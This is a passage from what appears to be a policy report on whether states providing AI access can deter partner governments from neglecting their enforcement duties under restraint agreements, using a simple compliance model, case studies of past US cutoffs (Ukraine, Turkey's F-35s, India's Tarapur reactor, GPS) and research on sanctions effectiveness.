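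A firm can also cut off or limit a customer on its own initiative. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said he refused an emergency request that September to extend coverage to Sevastopol in Crimea, where the Russian fleet was anchored. In February 2023, SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Chavez notes that SpaceX didn't need an order from the US government to set these limits.

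A restraint agreement between governments would not automatically remove that discretion. A firm might drop a partner that was enforcing well because it disliked how the partner's army used the model or because the contract had stopped making money. The partner could not reduce this risk through good conduct. A 5 percent risk each quarter lowers the ceiling only to 4.9, as with an agreement whose end is uncertain, but it could do more to discourage a partner from signing.

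### Proving neglect

The provider has to notice shirking before it can punish it. Neglect may leave nothing to find, unlike a forbidden act, which usually leaves evidence such as a data centre full of smuggled chips. If customs officers found no smuggled chips this quarter, they may have stopped looking, or there may have been none to find.

Suppose honest customs officers stop 30 percent of smuggled consignments and neglectful ones stop 10 percent. Each quarter, American intelligence learns of ten consignments that smugglers tried to send through the port, and how many of them customs stopped. If the provider cut off access whenever customs stopped none of the ten, it would catch a neglectful partner in 35 percent of quarters (0.9¹⁰) and punish an honest one in 3 percent (0.7¹⁰).

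Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence. If f is the chance of punishing an honest partner in any quarter, then shirking adds only p − f to a risk the partner already runs. The condition for compliance becomes

c ≤ d(p − f)(b − a)/(1 − d + dp),

and the ceiling is 4.8. If the provider instead cuts off access whenever customs stops fewer than two consignments, it catches neglect 74 percent of the time but punishes an honest partner 15 percent of the time, and the ceiling falls to 4.5.

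The cautious rule therefore deters slightly more, even though it catches less than half as many shirkers. It also takes much longer to cut off an honest partner by mistake, about nine years on average compared with 20 months under the second rule. Because a permanent cutoff is such a severe penalty, the provider can wait for strong evidence and still deter shirking.

Partial neglect is harder to catch. A partner whose officers stop 20 percent of consignments would trigger the cautious rule only 11 percent of the time. If this saves it half the cost of enforcement, the rule deters it only up to a cost of 4.0. A partner that wants to shirk may therefore do best to let standards slip a little, as an honest but badly funded customs service might.

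An agreement can make neglect easier to prove by specifying duties that outsiders can count. If the partner has promised fifty inspections a quarter, with foreign observers at ten of them, a missing inspection is a clear breach, and proving it takes no statistics. But the partner can still carry out all fifty badly, for example by warning each site a week ahead.

The provider also has to decide whether the government is to blame. Smugglers may have bribed one officer, or fooled a diligent one with dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. The government's response to a warning is probably the best guide. A government that prosecutes a bribed officer and tightens its checks seems less to blame than one that does nothing, even if the same number of chips got through beforehand.

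The June dispute suggests how contentious such judgements could be. Engineers could reproduce Amazon's jailbreak, yet Anthropic and the government still disagreed about how serious it was. Evidence of slack port inspections would be less clear, and some would come from informants or intercepted messages that the provider did not want to reveal, so other partners would see a state punished without being shown the proof.

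### What a cutoff costs the provider

A permanent cutoff has the same weakness as a partner's promise to enforce. The provider has good reason to threaten it, but less reason to carry it out. Once the partner has shirked, ending access forever will not bring the inspections back, and the provider's firms lose a customer. If sales to the partner earn them 3 a quarter, they lose 60 in present value.

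Keeping other partners enforcing can justify that loss. Suppose enforcement by each of them is worth 2 a quarter to the provider, or 40 in present value. If cutting off one shirking partner keeps even two others enforcing, the benefit covers the loss. A provider's threat should therefore be more believable when it has many partners than when it has one. The threat is also more believable against a small customer than against a large one whose loss would noticeably hurt the finances of the provider's firms.

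The calculation leaves out how customers elsewhere would react. Milward told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft would soon be out of business if it chose to cut off its customers. Even a bank in a country that has kept all its promises may start looking for another supplier after seeing a neighbouring country cut off.

A cutoff would also hurt people with no influence over port inspections. If hospitals in the partner country use the model to sort emergency patients, suddenly losing it could injure some patients, and newspapers in the provider's country would report it. A democratic government might well hesitate to do that to an ally, and the ally could count on this. Exempting hospitals would make the threat easier to carry out but leave the partner with less to lose.

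Costs do not always stop governments, however. In June the Trump administration forced Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its newest product from both American and foreign customers. That suggests the administration will tolerate a lot of commercial damage, at least for a few weeks and when officials think national security is at stake. But Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist, and the administration may have minded Anthropic's losses less than those of a company it was on better terms with.

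Threats can also work before anyone carries them out. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, Chavez writes, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. But MBaer was a small bank that could not operate without dollars, and its own regulator was already closing it, so the threat met little resistance. A state with other AI models to choose from would be harder to pressure.

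### Smaller penalties

A partner's doubts about the threat can matter a great deal, depending on what it doubts. It might think that each time it is caught shirking, there is a 50 percent chance the provider will be too busy or too divided to act. That halves p in the original formula but lowers the ceiling only from 5.4 to 5.0, because a partner that escapes once may not escape the next time.

Now suppose instead that the partner sees a 50 percent chance that the provider is bluffing and will never cut anyone off. If the provider catches the partner shirking and does nothing, the partner learns that it can shirk forever. That possibility makes shirking the first time much more tempting, and the ceiling falls by half, to 2.7.

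By the same reasoning, a one-year suspension that the partner is sure will happen, with a ceiling of 3.8, deters more than a permanent cutoff that it considers less than 70 percent likely. The provider is also more likely to carry out a suspension, because its firms expect their customer back. This comparison puts numbers on Schelling's argument that threats of small cuts in aid are easier to believe than a threat to end it.

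The provider can choose still milder steps.

| Step | What the partner loses | Harm to bystanders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower usage limits | Its least valuable uses, if it chooses what to drop | Small if essential services come first | A small cut may hardly matter |
| Delayed access to new models | Its lead over countries that rely on open-weight models | Very small, since nobody yet depends on the new model | Works slowly, and loses force where open-weight models are as good |
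| Loss of the most capable tier | The best models for work such as cyber defence | Small at first, but attackers may benefit | Weakens a partner the provider may want well defended |
| Full suspension | All access for a period | Large | Expensive for both sides, and it may end enforcement for the duration |

Firms already use most of these methods for other reasons. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic capped many subscribers' use of it at half their weekly allowance. Approved customers got GPT-5.6 before everyone else. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had chosen, and the government first restored access to an approved list of them.

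The approved lists also avoid the problem that made the June order blunt. Anthropic could not find and remove every foreigner among its users, but it could readily supply a short list of organisations it knew. The most capable models are therefore the easiest to withhold from one state, as long as companies keep releasing them by invitation. They also have the weakest open-weight alternatives.

Open-weight models are three to nine months behind, so a partner that has to wait a year for each new American model could download something as good in the meantime. Extending the delay beyond that gap deprives the partner of almost nothing more.

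In the compliance model, a mild penalty can do surprisingly well. Suppose that a partner caught shirking loses benefits worth 2 a quarter for a year, a fifth of what access is worth to it. It has to keep enforcing during that year, and if the provider catches it shirking again, it loses everything permanently. The first penalty deters shirking as long as

c ≤ dp × 2(1 + d + d² + d³),

which gives a ceiling of 3.5. Suspending all access for a year gives 3.8. The two are so close because a suspended partner stops enforcing and saves the cost, which softens the blow, whereas a partner on reduced access has to go on paying for its inspections. The provider also keeps the inspections, along with most of its revenue.

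A reduced quota still depends on the threat of a full cutoff. A partner certain that the provider would never impose one could ignore the reduced quota and stop enforcing altogether. Early penalties can help by showing that the provider acts on what it finds, but a provider that has only reduced quotas has not shown that it would accept its own losses from ending access.

Gradual pressure does not work on every target either. The United States targeted individual ICC officials first and the court itself some 20 months later, with warnings and grace periods along the way. For instance, after Washington added more names in August 2026, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave those doing business with them until 17 September to wind down their dealings. The court did not yield, because Washington's demands would have compromised the work it exists to do. In the model's terms, its cost of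 complying was far above any ceiling. Port inspections should be easier to obtain, unless the partner comes to see them as a question of sovereignty.

A partner also has to know in advance which conduct brings which penalty, and American policy currently gives it little guidance. By mid-October the Trump administration had not published the framework it uses to vet new AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the framework as a de facto licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If a new model reached a partner three months late under such a system, the partner could not tell whether Washington was punishing it for its customs enforcement or had not finished reviewing the model.

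## Did cutting off partners work in other fields?

No state appears to have lost access to AI for failing to enforce required limits on it, so the nearest evidence comes from older kinds of dependence on the United States. In March 2025, the United States cut off intelligence and weapons to Ukraine, which conceded within days. It also cut off fighter jets to Turkey and reactor fuel to India, but neither country did what Washington wanted. China and Europe built their own satellite navigation systems partly because they feared losing access to the American one.

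### Ukraine, March 2025

In late February 2025 President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office. The United States then froze military aid, and on 5 March it restricted intelligence sharing, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. Six days later, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire with Russia. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the United States agreed in return to resume both.

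Ukraine had very little to fall back on. It could keep firing the shells it already had, but it couldn't stockpile intelligence about events that hadn't happened yet. European allies could send some weapons, but it was much less clear whether anyone could replace American intelligence. The Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, put that question to the historian Calder Walton within days. In the compliance model's terms, the value of the supply (b) far exceeded the value of the fallback (a).

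Ukraine conceded less than it seemed to, though. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine accepts interim ceasefire as US resumes intelligence sharing and military aid* (2025) quotes the joint statement, which made the ceasefire "subject to acceptance and concurrent implementation by the Russian Federation". Russia did not accept it on those terms, so Ukraine never had to stop fighting. The US and Ukraine also promised to conclude a deal on Ukrainian minerals as soon as possible, but they had already planned to sign that deal on the day of the quarrel.

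Both of Ukraine's concessions were also one-time acts. A government under missile attack will sign a statement to get its warnings back, but that is weak evidence that the fear of another pause would keep customs officers working properly for years.

Ukraine's European allies have since paid for more of its weapons, including American ones. The supply now depends less on the US budget, but the US government still has to approve the sales.

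### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for $2.5 billion (Goodwin, *Cancels F-35 Sale to Turkey*). Turkey was also a partner in the American-led programme to build the F-35 stealth fighter. Washington warned Turkey that it could not have both the S-400 and the F-35, and took Turkish pilots out of F-35 training. The first Russian shipments arrived in July 2019 anyway. Within a week the White House removed Turkey from the programme and cancelled delivery of the 100 aircraft Turkey had ordered (AIN, *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program*, 2019).

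The United States made this believable threat in advance and carried it out promptly, but it still failed. Turkey kept the missiles for years afterwards, despite the sanctions Washington imposed on its arms-procurement agency in December 2020.

Removal from the F-35 program denied Turkey jets that it did not yet have at home. Lockheed Martin had formally handed over the first one in June 2018, but it stayed in the United States for training, and the Turkish air force kept flying its older F-16s. Giving way would also have been expensive and, by then, publicly humiliating, because it meant abandoning the S-400 system that Turkey had already bought and begun to receive. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the removal unjustified and complained that Washington had never answered its proposal for a working group, involving NATO, on whether the S-400 really endangered the F-35.

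The United States also had a defensive reason for removing Turkey, so it would be harsh to call the episode simply failed coercion. The White House said that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform", according to DW's *US removes Turkey from F-35 program* (2019). Removing Turkey protected the aircraft's secrets whatever Turkey did next. Similarly, a provider that found its partner letting smugglers copy its technology would have good reason to end supply even if the partner never changed its behavior, which makes the threat easier to believe.

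Removing Turkey from the F-35 programme also caused problems for the United States. Turkish firms made many of the jet's parts, so the programme had to find other suppliers, as PBS reported in *U.S. kicking NATO ally Turkey out of fighter program* (2019). The Pentagon planned to take until March 2020 to wind down Turkey's role.

Turkey has only partly replaced the United States as a supplier of fighter jets. In 2025 it agreed to buy Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain, and it is developing its own fighter, but the first prototypes use American engines.

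### Fuel for Tarapur

American firms helped build Tarapur, a nuclear power station near Mumbai. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply it with fuel for 30 years, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and four years later the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. After a grace period, the act barred exports of reactor fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless they accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. American law counted India as one of these countries. India allowed inspectors into Tarapur but refused to open all its other facilities.

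The United States hesitated for years before cutting off India's supply of nuclear fuel. India asked for 19.8 tonnes in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later, and the United States delayed both requests while it tried to negotiate wider inspections. In May 1980 it decided to approve them, although India had conceded nothing. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor that a major reason was the wish for closer ties with India, given the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran (*India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium*, 1980). President Carter told Congress much the same (*Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, 1980), then lobbied senators to let the shipments through.

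Stopping supply could also have weakened US control over the fuel already delivered. Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, and India argued that if the United States broke its promise to supply Tarapur, India would no longer be bound by its own promises about what it did with the used fuel. The past deliveries therefore gave India leverage over the United States.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as India's fuel supplier, as India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that October. French fuel arrived in May 1983. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a historian's study of the American concessions, traces the idea to late 1979, when the Carter administration was looking for a "non-US, non-Soviet option" because it worried that the Soviet Union would step in and gain influence over India. By helping India find another supplier, the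 United States gave up most of what the cutoff might have achieved.

Some of the pressure did hurt India. Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo on spare parts forced Tarapur's operators to cut the rating of its two reactors from 210 megawatts each to 160, a loss of nearly a quarter of the station's capacity. France had stepped in to supply fuel, but no friendly government made up for this loss. India still did not agree to inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

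France stopped supplying uranium to Tarapur in 1993. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some officials in India's atomic energy department suspected a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. India still has not signed the treaty, and it later bought fuel from China and Russia. Over three decades, it used four foreign suppliers without making the concession Washington had asked for.

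### What other customers did

The nuclear trade offers some evidence for the previous section's worry that a cutoff would frighten customers elsewhere. The United States also enriched uranium for foreign power stations, raising the share of the type of uranium that reactors can use. A 1979 memo at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reported that foreign customers had ended eight enrichment contracts since June 1978. The three most recent were for West German reactors. The European agency responsible cited "security of supply" and doubts about how promptly the United States would issue export licences under the new Act.

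This surprised American officials, because their terms were better than any other supplier's. It is fairly good evidence, because these customers gave up a cheaper or more flexible contract to avoid the risk of being cut off, even though the United States had not done this to any of them.

But the Act was only one reason the United States looked unreliable. Its enrichment plants had run out of spare capacity by 1974, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, and it then took no new orders for about five years. The memo lists four more contracts that the United States lost because the customers had cancelled or delayed their power stations.

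The reactor figures are even harder to interpret. American companies won 86 percent of reactor exports outside the communist countries between 1970 and 1973, but less than half between 1974 and 1979. In *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), GAO, Congress's audit office, could not determine whether stricter policy had caused the fall. Most of that period came before the 1978 Act. Foreign companies had also become strong competitors, some using technology that American firms had sold them. These one-off transfers of know-how had helped create alternative suppliers, which later made American conditions easier to refuse.

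On this evidence, stricter terms probably cost the United States some enrichment business, and nobody has shown that they caused most of its decline.

### Did suppliers' conditions slow the spread of the bomb?

Tarapur suggests that conditions on supply achieve little, but it is a single case, and India had already tested a nuclear device. Scholars who compare many countries conclude that such conditions are more effective.

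In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons studied how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements. After 1974, most big suppliers of nuclear technology would help only countries that joined, and Gibbons finds that this offer was an effective way to persuade governments to join. Countries that joined had more to lose if they later started a bomb programme. A restraint agreement would offer a similar bargain, giving countries access to a valuable technology if they accepted limits and inspections.

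*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that nuclear assistance is an important cause of proliferation. This conflicts with the previous finding less than it appears to, because Kroenig counts only sensitive transfers, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. These give a country the means to make bomb material and keep making it. A reactor that runs on imported fuel does this less directly and leaves the country dependent on its supplier. Together, the two findings favour supplying a service and withholding the means of production, though a supplier then has to stop its competitors from selling what it withholds. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) describes how the United States tried to do this with France and West Germany in the 1970s. It only partly succeeded, because both had commercial and strategic reasons to sell.

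*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*). Countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one.

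This correlation has other possible explanations. Countries that depended on the United States often also had its military protection, so they had less need for a bomb, and more countries were joining the NPT over the same years. Still, the scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, generally agreed that it made a strong case for the effect of these sanctions.

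If Miller is right, the timing of a threat matters a great deal. By the time India faced the 1978 Act, it had paid for its programme and built a political consensus around it. This suggests that, under a restraint agreement, the fear of losing access would be more effective at stopping a country from starting a prohibited training project than at making it close one.

### Satellite navigation

The US Department of Defense owns GPS and lets anyone use the civilian signal for free. For years it deliberately limited that signal's accuracy to about 100 metres through a feature called Selective Availability. Only the American government and selected allies receive a more precise, encrypted signal (NDU Press, 2022).

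China's leaders decided to build their own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, according to *BeiDou*, an article from the US National Defense University. The Chinese army had fired missiles over the strait and lost track of them when GPS was unexpectedly disrupted. A retired Chinese officer called this an "unforgettable humiliation", as Chan reported in the South China Morning Post, but his account does not establish that the United States interfered on purpose. Liu (2020), in *Satellite Supremacy*, traces China's concern about foreign navigation systems back to the 1980s and dates a state plan to develop the technology to 1986.

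Europe had even less of an incident to point to. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* says that the United States degraded GPS during the Gulf War of 1991, which added to European fears. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* (1996) says that the Pentagon switched off Selective Availability, its deliberate degrading of the civilian signal, during that war, so civilian receivers would have become more accurate. European governments were troubled by Washington's ability to degrade or deny the signal. The United States ended Selective Availability in May 2000 but kept the ability to bring it back, and Europe went ahead with its own system, Galileo.

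Neither replacement was quick or cheap. China completed its global network in 2020, about 24 years after the crisis. Galileo had cost more than €10 billion by the time of Brexit, according to the NZ Herald. Britain had put £1 billion into it and then lost the right to use its encrypted military signals. The government announced that it would build its own system, which analysts expected to cost billions, but dropped the plan in 2020. Britain could do without one because it still had GPS.

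The United States never publicly demanded anything in return for GPS, so the case cannot show whether a threat to withdraw it would have worked. It does show that partners may spend heavily on a replacement even without a confirmed cutoff. Fear of Washington was only part of the reason for building both systems, since partners also wanted prestige and hoped for commercial gain.

### How often do sanctions work?

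Four cases are too few to give a success rate, but political scientists have tried to estimate one from hundreds of economic sanctions, which include trade embargoes and cuts in aid. The best-known collection, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases between 1914 and 2000. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender, the country imposing sanctions, got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. A case can therefore count as a success even if the sender got only part of what it wanted, as long as the sanctions made a substantial difference.

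The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data cover many more cases, including trade disputes and threats that nobody carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases. It defines success in three ways and calculates the success rate under each definition twice, once counting unknown and unfinished cases as failures and once leaving them out.

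| Data | What counts as success | All cases | Known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions contributed substantially | About a third | – |
| TIES, strict | The target gave way, wholly or partly | 27% | 38% |
| TIES, broad | The target gave way or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |
| TIES, by comparison | The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 32% | 44% |

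The same record can thus give a success rate of 27 percent or 56 percent, depending on the definition of success. Robert Pape applied a stricter standard to an earlier version of the Hufbauer data and accepted only 5 percent of the cases as successes. The rate also depends on how researchers divide up cases. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States threatened many governments that would not exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court, and TIES records that single campaign as 71 cases.

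In the Hufbauer data, sanctions worked in 51 percent of cases where the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, and in 30 percent of the others. Financial sanctions alone, which mostly meant cutting economic aid, succeeded in 36 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for trade restrictions alone. Losing aid is probably the closest match to losing subsidised AI. Port inspections seem a modest demand, but a government might not see foreign observers in its data centres that way if it considered them an insult to its sovereignty.

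The evidence on timing is less encouraging. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* reports that successful episodes in this collection lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5. In TIES, which includes brief threats and trade disputes, about half of all cases with a known end ended within a year. Open-weight models catch up quickly, so an AI cutoff that needed four years to work would be of little use.

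Hufbauer and colleagues also advise governments to "slam the hammer" instead of tightening sanctions slowly. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of its national income on average, about twice as much as failed ones, and slow pressure gives a government time to adjust and rally its public. Schelling argued instead for small, graduated penalties, but he was concerned with keeping a bargain going, while most sanctions try to force a change on a government that has already refused. A small penalty still seems a sensible start for a partner that has let its inspections slip a little. Once a government has openly repudiated its duties, the sanctions record supports imposing heavy penalties early.

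### Are friends easier to move than enemies?

Providers would mostly offer AI to friendly states, and in the Hufbauer data friendly states give way more often. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where prior relations were cordial, 33 percent where they were neutral and 19 percent where they were hostile. Friendly states have more trade and aid to lose. They also worry less about future conflict, and Drezner attributed North Korea's resistance to that worry.

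However, the advantage disappears for modest demands, where the success rate was 50 percent against friendly states, 68 percent against neutral ones and 13 percent against hostile ones. The groups are small, so the difference between friendly and neutral states may be chance, but these figures give a provider no reason to expect an ally to yield more readily than a neutral country.

*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested the question more thoroughly on an earlier version of TIES. Researchers can often get the result they expect by choosing which other factors to control for, so the paper ran a regression with every combination of 18 possible influences on success, 262,143 in all. A formal alliance between the two states had no consistent effect. It looked helpful in some combinations and harmful in others, which may explain why earlier studies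 contradicted one another.

This result must differ from that of Hufbauer and colleagues partly because the two measure different things. Countries can be on good terms without an alliance, and allies such as Turkey and the United States can be on bad terms. TIES also contains hundreds of trade disputes, many between allies.

In every kind of analysis, sanctions worked more often when they threatened or imposed severe costs on the target, and when they went through an international institution. The first finding agrees with the compliance model. The second is a reason for a provider to have an international body rule on breaches, if it can tolerate the delay. Offers of benefits also seemed to make threats more effective, though less consistently.

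### The threats that leave no trace

All these figures share a problem, because the most effective threats never have to be carried out. A government that would give way to avoid a cutoff does best to do so before it starts, which spares both sides the harm. The governments that are cut off are therefore largely those that had already decided they could bear it.

In the compliance model, suppose a provider has ten partners whose enforcement costs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 a quarter. With a ceiling of 5.4, the threat of a cutoff keeps the first five enforcing, and they keep their access. The other five shirk until the provider catches them and cuts them off permanently. A historian who studied only the cutoffs would find five cases and no successes, and might conclude that the provider had no leverage.

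Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for successes that are missed when threats work and sanctions are never imposed. He collected 195 disputes in which the United States wanted another country to open its markets, protect workers or obey environmental rules. In these areas, US law often requires officials to announce a threat formally before they act. The United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them in 135 of the disputes, and it won significant concessions in 67 percent of these. It imposed sanctions in the other 60 and succeeded in 42 percent. A concession counted as significant only if the target put it into practice.

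The comparison slightly overstates how well threats work, because a threat that fails and leads to sanctions is counted in the other group. If all 195 disputes began with a threat, then threats alone worked in 90 of them, or 46 percent, which is not much better than the sanctions did afterwards. The more useful figure is that 90 of the 115 successes, almost four-fifths, came without any sanctions, so anyone who looked only at imposed sanctions would have missed them.

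TIES shows a similar pattern over a wider range of disputes. By the broad definition of success, 262 of its 576 successes came before the sender had imposed any sanctions. If unknown outcomes count as failures, senders succeeded in 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat and in 37 percent of the cases where they imposed sanctions.

Threats over military and political matters are harder to find, since both governments usually prefer to keep them quiet. Only five of the 116 cases in the second edition of the Hufbauer data ended with a threat. Drezner's search for Russian pressure on neighbouring states in the 1990s suggests that such lists can miss many cases. He counted 39 threats or sanctions, with a success rate of 59 percent, while the institute behind the Hufbauer data had listed five, with a success rate of 40 percent.

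Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, tried to correct for the problem by jointly estimating which disputes lead to sanctions and which sanctions succeed. He found that the two processes are linked, as the argument predicts. Drezner objects that this model has no separate stage for threats, where most of the hidden successes should be.

Selection can also make leverage look greater than it is. A government that expects a threat to fail may never make it, so the threats on record tend to be those more likely to work. The claim that threats succeeded elsewhere needs evidence beyond the failed cutoffs themselves, such as the announced threats Drezner studied or the fall in new nuclear programmes after American law made sanctions more likely.

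Turkey and India are poor guides to how an average partner would behave. Both knew what they stood to lose and went ahead, so they represent only the states that a threat had already failed to deter. Ukraine had far less notice, and its government had not chosen to accept the loss of American intelligence, so its response may be better evidence of how a threat affects a dependent state. But few partners will ever need AI as badly as Ukraine needed warning of missile attacks.

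### How the cases compare with AI access

| | Ukraine | Turkey | India (Tarapur) | Satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the US withdrew | Intelligence and weapons deliveries | 100 fighters on order and a share in making them | Reactor fuel, then spare parts | Nothing confirmed; civilian accuracy limited until 2000 |
| What it wanted | Agreement to a ceasefire proposal | No Russian S-400s | Inspection of all nuclear facilities | Nothing |
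| Fallback | Weak, especially for intelligence | Older jets; Russian and European suppliers | French fuel, which the US helped to arrange | None at first |
| Response | Gave way six days after losing intelligence | Refused | Refused | China and Europe built their own systems |
| Replacement | Partial, mainly in who pays for weapons | Partial, from 2025 | French fuel within a year of the US proposal | About two decades |

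The intelligence that Ukraine lost is the closest match to API access. It arrives continuously and goes out of date quickly, and the provider can stop it within hours. The comparison is strongest for a cyber-defence agency that relies on the newest models during an attack. The comparison is weak for most other uses, because a partner that loses an American model can switch to an open-weight one, while Ukraine had no comparable substitute for the intelligence.

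The F-35 cutoff looks more like refusing a partner the next generation of chips or model weights. The partner keeps using what it has, so the loss is easier to bear at first. Turkey also helped make the aircraft, much as the Netherlands helps make AI chips.

Tarapur resembles any AI benefit that sits on the partner's soil but needs something from abroad to keep running. Its fuel is like the expiring keys of a sealed deployment, and its spare parts are like the servicing of a chip factory. A sealed model would be harder to keep running after a cutoff than Tarapur was, because France could make fuel that fitted an American reactor, but no other supplier could issue the provider's keys. The partner could still switch to a different model. American officials might prefer it to use one from a friendly country, for the same reason they preferred French fuel to Soviet fuel.

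GPS resembles API access mainly in how partners reacted to depending on a service that another state could stop. The civilian signal goes to everyone, so the United States could not easily have cut off just one user, as it could with an API. The encrypted signal is more like the most capable AI models, which are available only to approved organisations.

Training a frontier model from scratch could take a partner years and cost billions, as Europe's Galileo navigation system did, but downloading an open-weight model takes hours. A government that fears a cutoff can therefore make itself much safer at low cost, and it has reason to do so before any dispute begins.

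## Why do partners want control of their own?

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a provider cuts off API access, but it loses the best models, and by then it may have given up things it cannot get back. A restraint agreement could require a partner to close its own AI programme or join sanctions against a neighbour. After doing either, the partner needs the provider more than it did when it signed, and the provider can demand more for the same access. Economists call this hold-up. Vernon's mining companies faced it once they had invested in a mine, and a partner faces it under a restraint agreement that offers API access in return.

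### What the partner gives up

Suppose that access is worth 10 a quarter, as before, and that the partner's own AI programme gives it a fallback worth 4. The partner closes the programme as part of the deal, its researchers take other jobs, and its fallback drops to 2. Before signing, the partner would have refused any duties whose burden exceeded 6 a quarter. Now it will accept a burden of almost 8 to keep access.

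If the provider raises its demands to 7, the partner keeps 3 a quarter. That is less than the 4 it had before the deal but more than the 2 it would get by leaving, so it would stay. It would not shirk either, because its weaker fallback has raised the compliance ceiling to 7.2. A government that expects this has good reason not to sign.

Sanctions against a neighbour can have a similar effect. Lost trade may not return when the sanctions end. If the neighbour retaliates with cyberattacks, the partner will need the provider's best defensive models more than before.

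A partner with continuing duties has some protection against hold-up. If the provider demands more for access, the partner's customs officers can stop searching containers. But a partner that has already closed a laboratory has nothing to withhold. Hold-up is therefore most dangerous when a partner makes one large sacrifice in return for revocable access. In that case, both sides have reason to prefer a one-off transfer, and they can make the exchange in stages.

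Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, considers a particularly hard case, in which the United States wants China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might worry that the United States would break the agreement, keep complete control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return for a major sacrifice. Justen thinks ordinary benefits might not be enough, and that the United States might also have to share power, for example by giving China a say in the use of the most advanced US models.

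Governments have to believe in a benefit before they give anything up for it, and Justen notes that how hard they are to convince depends partly on how revocable the benefit is. API access can be revoked, so governments need more convincing to accept it than to accept transferred weights.

Justen suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart it if the United States broke the agreement. In the example above, this would keep the partner's fallback close to 4 and remove most of the provider's power to raise its demands. The partner would also keep much of what it needs to resume the work the agreement was meant to stop.

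Justen suggests that very advanced AI might one day let the leading country break almost any promise with few consequences. Other states might refuse deals with a provider now because they expect it to become that powerful, even if they are wrong.

Governments also have ordinary reasons to doubt a provider's offer. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical of AI promises, partly because rich countries so often miss their foreign aid targets. They note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target in 2023. They also warn about terms that would stop a recipient from developing competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud. Such terms would weaken the partner's fallback as soon as it signed, even if it had no AI programme of its own to shut down.

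### Cutoffs the partner did nothing to cause

A provider can harm a partner without wanting anything from it. In June, allies lost access to Anthropic's best models because of a dispute between the company and the US government. The compliance model can include this risk.

Let q be the chance in each quarter that access ends permanently for a reason unrelated to the partner's conduct. Even a partner that enforces perfectly then keeps its access into the next quarter only with probability 1 − q. This has the same effect as making the partner less patient, so d(1 − q) replaces d. Writing D for d(1 − q), the partner complies if

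c ≤ Dp(b − a)/(1 − D + Dp),

and joining the agreement, compared with relying on the fallback, is worth (b − a − c)/(1 − D). The table uses an enforcement cost of 2.5 a quarter for the last column.

| Chance of an arbitrary cutoff each quarter (q) | Chance within a year | Ceiling on enforcement costs | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 70 |
| 2% | 8% | 5.2 | 51 |
| 5% | 19% | 4.9 | 36 |
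| 10% | 34% | 4.5 | 24 |

With a 10 percent rate of arbitrary cutoffs, the ceiling is about a sixth lower and the value of joining is almost two-thirds lower. The partner keeps enforcing because it still expects to lose more by shirking than it saves. Shirking for one quarter saves it 2.5 and leads to an expected loss of 10, compared with 33 if there were no arbitrary cutoffs.

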